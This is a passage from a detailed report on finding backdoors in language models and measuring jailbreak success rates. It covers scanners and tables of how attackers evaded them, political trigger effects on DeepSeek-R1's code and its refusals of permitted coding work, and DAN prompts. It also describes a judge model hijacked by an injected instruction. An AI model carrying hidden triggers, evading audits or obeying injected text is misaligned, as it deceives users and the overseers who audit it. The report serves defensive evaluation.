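An earlier scanner searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues observed that when a model has learned a fixed malicious sentence, the first word of that sentence tends to bring out the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer to 20 harmless prompts. A clean model's continuations vary with the prompt, while a backdoored model's tend to converge on the same sentence. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can also test models whose weights are private.

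Shen and colleagues reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models, meaning that a randomly chosen backdoored model would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried BAIT on their own fixed-output models, it detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77% in Llama 3.1 and 43% in the small DeepSeek model. It did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma. These detection rates depend on the tester's threshold, so they don't directly contradict the 0.98, but they suggest that a scanner's results on its developers' own test set are a poor guide to its results elsewhere. That is also a reason for buyers to be cautious about Microsoft's 88%.

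### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

Microsoft's scanner relies on memorised text, so it may fail when the trigger is a subject rather than a phrase. For example, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with the Harry Potter series. Just mentioning Harry Potter was not enough to trigger the quotation. When they let the model generate text freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor.

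This tested only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one ordinary sampling setting instead of 510, and they didn't use the chat-template prompt as Microsoft does. Their backdoor was also harder to leak, because only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger and no single string occurred in all of them. But a real attacker would have good reason to design a backdoor the same way.

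Their own method compares the suspect with a public model that they assume to be clean. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. The researchers train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. The retrained copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part, because the ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The researchers then give both models a new set of prompts and measure how far apart the activations are at every layer:

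s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

A large difference suggests that the suspect model does something on prompt x that the copy never learned. The new set has 518 groups of ten prompts, and each group has one theme. For the Voldemort backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts activated the backdoor. This ranking would give a strong hint to an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger.

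The method ranked relevant groups well above chance in all eight backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tried, including four made by other researchers. It can also help a scanner like Microsoft's. Only one of the 512 free outputs was relevant, a question about *Goblet of Fire*, and it ranked second when the researchers sorted the outputs by the difference in activations.

This kind of audit only ranks the groups, so a person has to decide whether the top ones reveal anything sinister. Some group will always come first, even for a clean model, and about 26 of the 518 will always be in the top 5%. The researchers also acknowledge that they placed a few groups close to the triggers on purpose, which made the test easier than a real audit. When the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related subjects that could reveal it. For two models with such triggers, the ranking showed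 that someone had tampered with the models' handling of harmful requests, but it couldn't reveal the string. The tests included no long-form reasoning models and no mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each token), and DeepSeek-R1 is both.

A third approach examines the weights without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of a fine-tuned version to get ΔW, the full change made by fine-tuning. It then calculates how strongly this change affects each token k in the vocabulary. The effect is roughly the length of the vector ΔW·x_k, where x_k is a layer's typical input when the model reads that token.

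This number is nearly useless by itself, because all fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value σ(k) with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The token with the highest z is the best guess at a trigger token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It found a correct token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These models had at most half a billion parameters and used only six different trigger phrases, and all had learned the same hidden behaviour, agreeing with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. It is not known whether the method works on larger models. Khilar cites a different weights-based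 detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Khilar also tried to defeat the method, which few designers of scanners do so thoroughly:

| What the attacker does | Models in which the method found a trigger token |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also retrains those layers on clean data as camouflage | 10 of 12 |
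| Leaves the first 13 layers unchanged, then fills them with noise or with changes from a clean model | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model to keep the scanner's own measurement low | 0 of 8 |

Attackers gave up little to evade the scanner. The backdoor still worked every time in all eight models with noise in the first 13 layers. It also worked every time in the eight models trained against the scanner's measurement, using two trigger phrases and four attack strengths, and these models stayed as accurate on normal questions. Haselhorst and colleagues' method held up better when they trained the Voldemort model to resemble the clean one. The strongest version of this attack pushed the Harry Potter group down to 86th place, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% of triggers. They tried this on only one backdoor, so it is too early to say that hiding from their method always ruins the backdoor.

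Both methods need a model that is actually clean. Khilar's method needs the base model and several clean models derived from it. If one developer made both the base and the fine-tuned version, and the backdoor was already in the base, subtracting one from the other would remove the evidence.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely, because some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The paper's two main results differ in what the bank can examine.

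In one case, the bank can run the model but cannot look inside it. The firm adds a component that checks each application for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A valid signature, hidden in small details of the application, changes the decision. The firm can do this to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible, so no realistic amount of prompting would reveal the backdoor.

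In the other case, the bank can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The firm runs the normal training procedure on the bank's data but tampers with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are hard, such as problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

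This second result is the one relevant to open-weight models, but it covers only two simple designs: random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, and a pretrained model's weights are not. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, but it remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks with many layers and gives a stronger guarantee, which according to Khilar holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. However, it applies to a particular class of networks and not to language models such as DeepSeek-R1.

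An attacker who can only poison training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model solely through labels marking whether each training example should set off the hidden behaviour. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise them by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

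This proof is of limited help with a newly downloaded model, because the person who downloaded it has no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko says that detecting whether a backdoor exists is a separate problem. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who alters the weights directly or tampers with the randomness in training. A developer could do either, because they control the whole process.

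The theory rules out a general test that could examine any set of weights and certify it as free of backdoors. Neither line of theory shows that any real model has a backdoor, or that ordinary attackers can make one that every scanner will miss. The planted backdoors in the experiments above were often easy to find. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training process instead of the weights, with the developer proving that it followed the agreed procedure and used properly random numbers. That would require the developer's cooperation and cost much more than ordinary training.

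### DeepSeek-R1 and political trigger words

The best-known evidence of trigger-like behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 came from guessing likely triggers and testing them, not from a weight scanner. CrowdStrike, a US security company, investigated whether politically sensitive words affected the code the model wrote (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). It ran the full model directly, without the filters DeepSeek might add to its app.

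CrowdStrike took 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the model's instructions. One version described the model only as an assistant that generates code. The others added details unrelated to the task, such as the type of organisation, where it was based or who ran it. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, making 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts for each model in the study. A language model then graded the security of the code from 1 to 5.

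With no added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose by 8.2 percentage points to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this relative increase of 43% as "almost 50%". Mentions of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority there, also led to significantly less secure code.

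The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. Each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers, and a difference of 8.2 points between two groups of that size would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, a few differences of that size are likely even if the words have no effect. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it allowed for this. The similar effect across several related subjects is more persuasive than any single figure. CrowdStrike also found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, though the two models are too closely related to count as independent evidence.

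The grading adds some uncertainty. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. If its mistakes were equally common with and without the political words, they would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. But CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge's input included those words, which might have influenced its grades.

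If the effect is real, someone might have planted it, or it might be a side effect of other training. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. That association could then have affected unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

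The size of the effect supports that explanation. An increase from 19% to 27.2% would be of little use to an attacker, who could not count on any particular program being vulnerable. By comparison, when Bullwinkel and colleagues planted an insecure-code backdoor in Phi-4-mini, the trigger raised the share of vulnerable code from about 15% to 88%. The supposed triggers are also well-known political subjects that critics of DeepSeek would think to test, whereas an attacker would normally choose something obscure.

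DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after writing a detailed plan in its reasoning trace. One would expect such refusals from a model trained to avoid the subject. They would make little sense as part of a secret attack, because users would notice them. Haselhorst and colleagues found a related pattern in Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compared the original model with the version trained to follow instructions on 518 groups of prompts, and the two differed most on the group about politically sensitive Chinese topics. They add that such a comparison can't establish whether anyone intended the result.

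None of this rules out that someone planted the behaviour deliberately. A careful attacker might prefer a small effect because it looks accidental, and CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Still, a side effect of political training explains both the insecure code and the refusals without anyone having planned an attack.

The cause makes little difference to a programmer who receives the vulnerable code. A scanner built to find planted triggers could easily miss an effect this small. Microsoft's scanner reports an insecure-code backdoor only if a candidate trigger more than doubles the rate of vulnerabilities, so it would not flag a 43% increase. CrowdStrike recommends testing a coding assistant in the setting where it will be used. For a company with customers in Tibet, that means including the word "Tibet" in the test prompts.

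## Testing behaviour with fixed attack prompts

CrowdStrike had to guess which words might affect the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Testing for known jailbreaks is easier, because the tester can send the model a list of attack prompts and calculate the attack success rate (ASR). But the ASR is easy to misread. In early 2025, two teams tested DeepSeek-R1 with harmful requests. One reported an ASR of 100%, while the other found no harmful answers. They could both be right, because the ASR depends on the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts and the judge.

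### From one prompt to a percentage

garak is a free scanner that automates this kind of test. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a tool that sends packets to computers on a network and analyses the responses. It has four main parts:

- A *generator* is the system under test, which can be anything that returns text, including a downloaded model.
- A *probe* is a set of prompts aimed at one kind of weakness.
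- A *detector* is garak's name for a judge.
- A *buff* alters the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing them or putting them into a code such as Base64.

One group of probes uses "DAN" ("do anything now") prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules. Suppose a tester chooses 20 of them. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt, because a model's output is partly random and a single reply may not be typical. The detector searches the 100 replies for a sign that the model has taken on the role, such as the marker "[DAN]". If 12 replies contain such a sign, the ASR is 12%. Garak displays the number of passes, so the result would appear on screen as 88/100.

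garak also saves every prompt, reply and grade, with the successful attacks in a separate file. Anyone with that file can read the 12 hits in a few minutes and decide whether they are real. A vendor that publishes only the percentage makes this check impossible.

The check is worth doing because a keyword search can misclassify replies. It counts a reply that begins with "[DAN]" as a hit even if the model then refuses, and it passes harmful instructions that lack the marker. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors recognise only one known problem. For toxic language and some other weaknesses, garak uses trained classifiers instead.

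Garak's *FAQ* says that the results do not have scientific validity. Different probes have no common scale, so 12% on one and 30% on another doesn't mean the second weakness is worse. Scores also change between versions of the scanner, according to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*. A buyer comparing two models should therefore make sure the tester used the same version and configuration for both.

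### What the rate counts

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the ASR of an attack method g on a model f, for a harmful task y, as:

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

HarmBench supplies the tasks, a judge and fixed settings, and the tester chooses the attack method. Of HarmBench's 510 tasks, 400 involve only text: 200 ordinary requests, 100 requests with background material and 100 requests for copyrighted text. The attack method turns each task into N prompts, x_1 to x_N. The model's reply to prompt x_i, cut off after T tokens, is f_T(x_i). The judge, c, scores each reply 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.

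Each symbol involves a choice by the evaluator. Mazeika and colleagues fixed T at 512 tokens because changing it could shift the ASR by up to 30% when the judge was a simple text search. That limit is too short for many reasoning models, whose traces can run to thousands of tokens before the answer begins.

The symbol f covers the model's configuration as well as its weights. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. A vendor usually tests a model with no system prompt or with the vendor's own. A company that adds strict or careless instructions is running a different system from the one the vendor measured.

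Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that many published success rates measure the share of goals that an attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG, an older method that adds a computed string of characters to the prompt. But the new method chose the most promising of 392 replies for each goal, while GCG had only one reply, so the two percentages don't show which method is better. Even if each reply had just a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98% of the time.

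### Cisco's 50 prompts

The best-known ASR for DeepSeek-R1 comes from a January 2025 test by Cisco and University of Pennsylvania researchers. They drew 50 tasks at random from HarmBench, ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each, and found a jailbreak for all 50, an ASR of 100%. The test cost less than $50, and people helped verify the successes.

The figure is the share of tasks for which the algorithm found a jailbreak. People often wrongly describe it as the model complying with 50 fixed prompts sent once each. Cisco's post doesn't give the number of attempts per task.

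A sample of 50 also leaves some room for luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of 50 successes in 50 independent tasks is p^50. To find the lowest plausible rate, one can ask which p would make that chance only 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 93% to 100%. A sample this small is adequate when the result is so extreme, but it gives less precise estimates in the middle of the scale. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's o1 model had an ASR of 26% in the same test, or 13 of 50 tasks, which gives an interval of about 15% to 40%.

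These intervals account only for random variation in which tasks were sampled. They apply to tasks like the ones Cisco sampled, attacked by the same algorithm at the same settings and graded in the same way. The sample covered six of HarmBench's seven categories of harm, so the intervals don't apply to all of HarmBench. A thousand more tasks from the same source would narrow the intervals but would not make the result more relevant to a hospital's chatbot.

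Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom got a very different result in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). They tested DeepSeek-R1 with risky questions in Chinese, based on a Chinese government standard, and used no jailbreaking algorithm. The model refused 67.6% of the questions, and they recorded a harm rate of 0%. If they had counted every answered question as harmful, the failure rate would have been 32.4%.

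Their definition of harm must also have been narrow, because the overall harm rate was zero even though, in one of their own examples, DeepSeek-R1 suggested ways to bring about age discrimination, or something close to it, through workplace culture. A buyer who saw only the 100% or only the 0% could not have guessed the other figure.

### Trying more than once

An attacker whose prompt fails can send it again. If the attempts are independent, an attack that works 6% of the time has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, by the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^k.

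Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests are much easier than others. Here are three imaginary models that all have an ASR of 6% on the first attempt:

| How the successes are spread | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 6% chance each time | 6% | 71% |
| Half the requests have a 12% chance and the rest never work | 6% | 46% |
| Six requests in 100 always work and the rest never do | 6% | 6% |

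To tell these models apart, a tester has to send each prompt several times rather than once, and keep the results for each prompt separate.

Temperature affects how successes are spread across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models at 49 different settings and collected 49 replies to each request at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which made those requests more likely to succeed at least once over repeated attempts.

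Cisco used a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most likely token. Cisco described this as the most conservative setting. The setting also makes results easier to reproduce, because the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. For that reason, a tester has to raise the temperature or vary the prompts to learn how a model responds to persistent attackers.

Repeating a plain request can be as effective as using a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from an earlier study and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had tested 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 attempts per request. The best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the comparison is rough.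 Anyone who reports a high success rate after many attempts should also report the rate for plain requests with the same number of attempts.

garak now reports a figure for repeated attempts, called hit@k. For a prompt with n replies, c of them successful, it is the chance that k replies picked from the n include at least one success:

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. garak averages the result over all prompts. In an example from garak's *Reporting*, each of five prompts succeeds once in five replies. The ordinary ASR is 20%, but hit@5 is 100% because every prompt worked once. Unlike the simple formula, this calculation accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts.

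Repeated replies also make a test look larger than it is. Five replies to each of 50 prompts give 250 results, but replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. If they were always identical, the 250 results would contain no more information than 50. A confidence interval that treats the 250 results as independent will be too narrow.

### How a judge decides

Everything so far assumes the judge grades replies correctly. The judge may be a keyword search, a classifier trained for the purpose, or a general language model with written criteria. HarmBench's judge for most tasks is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained on graded replies. It counts an attack as a success if the tested model did the harmful task or clearly tried to. If someone asks for a keylogger, a program that secretly records typing, the reply can count as a success even if the code doesn't work.

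Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its ability. That makes sense in a test of refusals, but a weak model can therefore have a high ASR while giving an attacker very little help.

Some replies are hard to grade under any rule:

- *Empty compliance.* The model agrees enthusiastically and then writes something vague or invented. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges count such replies as successes.
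- *Fiction.* The model puts the instructions into a story. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people graded replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and a reply that largely complied but presented the request as fictional got a 4. The researchers counted anything from 3 upwards as harmful.
- *Partial answers.* On the same scale, relevant information with important steps missing gets a 3, while subtle evasion gets a 2. The ASR depends on where the tester draws the line between them.
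- *Refusals that leak detail.* The model declines in the first sentence and explains the method in the next. A search for phrases like "I cannot" would record a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues tried several judges on replies of this kind, on harmless paragraphs and on answers to the wrong harmful request, and many of the judges handled them badly.

A judge can also fail because it lacks the necessary facts. *LLM as a Judge* describes a case from the security company Trend Micro, where Burton, Shala and Das, who wrote the paper, develop scanning software. They got DeepSeek-R1 to recommend installing a Python package called "mlj". MLJ is a real package, but for the programming language Julia. An attacker could publish malware under the invented Python name and wait for people to follow the model's advice. GPT-4, acting as judge, failed to detect the mistake. The Trend Micro team now uses a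 language model to extract the package names and ordinary software to look them up in the official package lists.

They found a similar problem when an attack made a model reveal its system prompt. The judge couldn't detect the leak until they gave it the real system prompt for comparison.

The reply under review can also contain an attack on the judge. In another test by Burton and colleagues, the target model decoded a hidden role-playing instruction and repeated it in its reply. The judge then followed the instruction and gave no grade. Even without an attack, language models tend to favour their own writing, according to research cited by Chouldechova and colleagues. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* recommends using a judge other than the model under test.

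### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge that is usually right can still produce a misleading attack success rate (ASR). Suppose it flags 95% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of harmless ones (its specificity), and that 5% of attacks actually succeed. Out of 1,000 replies, 50 are harmful, and the judge flags about 48 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless replies. The tester therefore reports an ASR of about 14% instead of 5%, and two-thirds of the apparent successes are mistakes.

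In general, if p is the true rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If a model fails on 5% of attack prompts, and the judge catches 95% of failures but wrongly flags 10% of safe responses, the measured failure rate would be 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.1425, or about 14%. With the same judge, the measured rate for a model that fails 95% of the time would be about 91%. As with file scanners, false alarms matter most when real failures are rare.

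A tester who knows the judge's error rates can turn the formula around:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This recovers the true 5%, but it is sensitive to small errors in the inputs. An observed rate of 14.25% would mean a true rate of about 3% if the specificity were really 88%, and about 7% if it were 92%. The tester therefore has to measure specificity on a large number of replies graded by people.

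Those replies should come from the model and the attack under test, because a judge can have different error rates on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Most of the judge's mistakes are false alarms on the first model and missed successes on the second, so the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%, although the models are equally safe.

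Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely for each request. For example, a model that never gives a harmful answer might be tested with a judge that has 90% specificity and makes its mistakes independently. If the tester collects 20 replies to each request and counts the request as a success when any reply is flagged, the ASR will be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

### How accurate judges are

Something like this happens in practice. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal attacked four open-weight models with requests from HarmBench. They collected 6,642 replies that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and had people grade them. Only 1,437 were harmful by the human grades, which is 22%. (The paper attaches the 22% to the harmless replies, but its counts show the reverse.)

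The researchers then tried four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. Three of the judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time. Asking several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes, and on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

The researchers left out every reply that StrongREJECT had not flagged, including the plain refusals that almost any judge can recognise. Over all replies, a judge would be wrong far less than half the time. But an ASR counts flagged replies as successful attacks, and most of these were false alarms.

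Judge errors distorted the results most for Best-of-N, the attack with the most attempts. It sends slightly altered copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, until the judge flags a reply as harmful. On one small model it appeared to be the strongest attack, but it became the weakest after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that were truly harmful. They suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

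Judges can also miss harmful replies. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of replies could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful replies that a judge missed. Deliberate attacks made some judges classify every harmful reply as safe. A model may therefore have a low ASR because the style of its harmful replies led the judge to miss them.

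The choice of judge can reverse which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of one jailbreak on two of Anthropic's models. With a rule-based judge, the ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. With a ChatGPT judge, the ASR was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

garak's developers have begun to measure their own detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that they compare each detector's grades with labelled replies, though language models supplied some of the labels and not every detector has been through the process. When the figures exist, garak uses them to adjust its confidence intervals. Otherwise the interval treats the detector as perfect. Two intervals in the same garak report can therefore have quite different meanings, and a buyer should check which detectors the developers have measured.

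### Comparing with other models

Even a correctly measured ASR is hard to judge without a comparison. In Cisco's test, DeepSeek-R1 had an ASR of 100%, and Futurism noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 had 96%, or 48 tasks out of 50. The two models differed on only two tasks, and if they were equally weak, both differences would favour the same model half the time by chance. The test therefore gives no good reason to think that DeepSeek-R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama 3.1, though both were clearly easier than o1.

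The comparison also weakens Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning for reasoning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Llama 3.1 did almost as badly without being a reasoning model, and o1, which is a reasoning model, did far better. The results fit a simpler explanation, that some developers put more effort than others into making their models resist jailbreaks.

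garak makes such comparisons automatically. It calculates how far a model's pass rate is from the average of a set of recent models, measured in standard deviations:

Z = (model's pass rate − average pass rate) / standard deviation

A positive Z means a model did better than average. But according to garak's *Calibration*, a model can have an excellent Z and a poor pass rate if the other models did even worse. Such a model may still not be good enough for a company to use in a customer-facing chatbot.

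### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything would have an ASR of 0%, but it would be useless. Testers therefore also need harmless prompts, especially ones that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer program. Refusing these prompts is called over-refusal.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) combines the two measurements. The researchers trained versions of Google's Gemma and Gemini models to ignore jailbreaks, then chose among them by the harmonic mean of their scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on HarmBench and 0% on OR-Bench, giving it an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 0%.

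Ordinary users would see a different rate of over-refusal from the one measured on such a set. As the researchers point out, they selected requests that look harmful, and most real requests don't. A company can get a better estimate by testing the model on a sample of its own users' questions, which would also show whether a "safer" model refuses work the company needs.

### Whether the answer would help an attacker

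Some test prompts are harmless. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues sent 50 times each were supposed to violate AI companies' rules, but they included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model has no reason to refuse. Of ten requests in the "political activities" category, the researchers found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. The 83% success rate therefore includes many harmless answers. It can still be compared with the jailbreak results, which had the same flaw, but it doesn't measure danger.

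Other requests are harmful, but answering them adds little to what a search engine already provides. One of HarmBench's creators took 20 requests from each of two older test sets, spent ten minutes on Google with each request, and found what it asked for in 55% and 50% of cases. The same test on 20 HarmBench requests that come with background material found none of the answers. With only 20 requests, the true share could be as high as about 17%, but the difference from the older sets is large.

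To find out whether a success matters, a tester has to check whether the output works, not only whether the model complied. The tester can run code on an isolated machine and ask a specialist to review instructions. This takes much longer than asking another language model, so a sensible compromise is to check a random sample of the successes and publish the share that would have been of real use.

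### When the test prompts are public

HarmBench is useful partly because it is public, so anyone can repeat a test and different teams can use the same requests. Developers can also use those requests for training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* reports adding role-play and other disguises to HarmBench requests to produce between 830 and 1,330 training examples. A buyer who later ran the same requests on the trained model would partly be measuring how well it had learned them.

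HarmBench's rules forbid tuning a model or an attack on its test requests, or on requests with the same meaning. Nobody can enforce this on a developer who doesn't publish the training data. Developers may also train on the requests by accident, since they appear on websites collected for training.

Even a careful check can miss some overlap. *HARC* (2026), which presents a method for making refusals more robust, compares the training data with the attack prompts used for testing. One training set, used for a rival method, shared no exact prompts with the tests but covered some of the same topics. A search for identical text would miss a reworded prompt, and there is no clear point at which a similar topic becomes the same question.

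By July 2026, some models refused nearly all HarmBench requests. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from the security firm Superagent, found that three of four models refused between 96% and 99% of requests, while the fourth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, refused 70.5%. The three high scores might reflect reliable caution or exposure to the test prompts during training, and Superagent acknowledged that the benchmark can't distinguish the two.

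The company hosting one of the models blocked three prompts before they reached the model, so Superagent left them out of the results. Someone who downloads the weights won't get the host's filter, so counting its blocks as refusals would have made the model look safer than it is.

A tester can look for signs of contamination by writing new requests with the same goals as the public ones and keeping them private. If a model refuses 98% of the public requests but only 80% of the new ones, it has probably learned something about the test. This comparison requires the new requests to be as hard as the public ones, which is difficult to guarantee. The new requests also stop being private once the tester sends them to a developer's own service, but the tester can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it locally.

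Known attacks also become less useful as developers train against them, which Derczynski and colleagues expected when they built garak. But FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Old prompts are therefore still worth running, because one that works exposes a weakness that anyone can look up. A failure is weaker evidence, since it may show only that the developer had seen the prompt.

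## Red-teaming with attacks that adapt to the model

An attacker whose first prompt fails can read the reply, change the prompt and try again. Red-teaming software imitates this, usually with a second language model as the attacker. These attacks often succeed against models that refuse nearly every prompt on a fixed list, but the success rate depends heavily on how capable the attacking model is and how many attempts it gets.

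### How the software searches for an attack

The tester starts with a goal, such as getting the target model to write malware. The software then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge decides whether the reply achieves the goal.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the reply and the judge's verdict and writes a new prompt.

The software stops when the judge reports a success or when it reaches a fixed budget, such as ten attempts.

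In a multi-turn attack, the prompts are successive messages in one conversation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *MT-JailBench* that each message can look harmless while the conversation as a whole leads towards the attack's goal. Many safeguards work best when a single message makes the harmful purpose explicit. After each reply, the attacking software can continue the conversation, reword its last message, return to an earlier point or stop.

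### Why the result is a lower bound

Suppose the software achieves 30 of 100 goals. A determined attacker could achieve the same 30 with the same attacks, and perhaps more with attacks that the software never tried. If T is the set of attacks in the test and U is the set of all possible attacks:

share of goals achievable with T ≤ share of goals achievable with U

The test measures the left side. A buyer would like to know the right side, but nobody can try every attack.

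*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and others on 12 recent defences whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed around each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

A weak attacker model also produces a low attack success rate (ASR). In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench tasks. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A low ASR may therefore mean that the target is robust, or only that the attacker was less capable than the target.

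An attack's success rate also depends on how many exchanges and restarts it is allowed. Zhang and colleagues tested one multi-turn method on OpenAI's GPT-5. It achieved 56.6% of the attack goals with up to 50 exchanges, but 31.8% with at most ten and no restarts.

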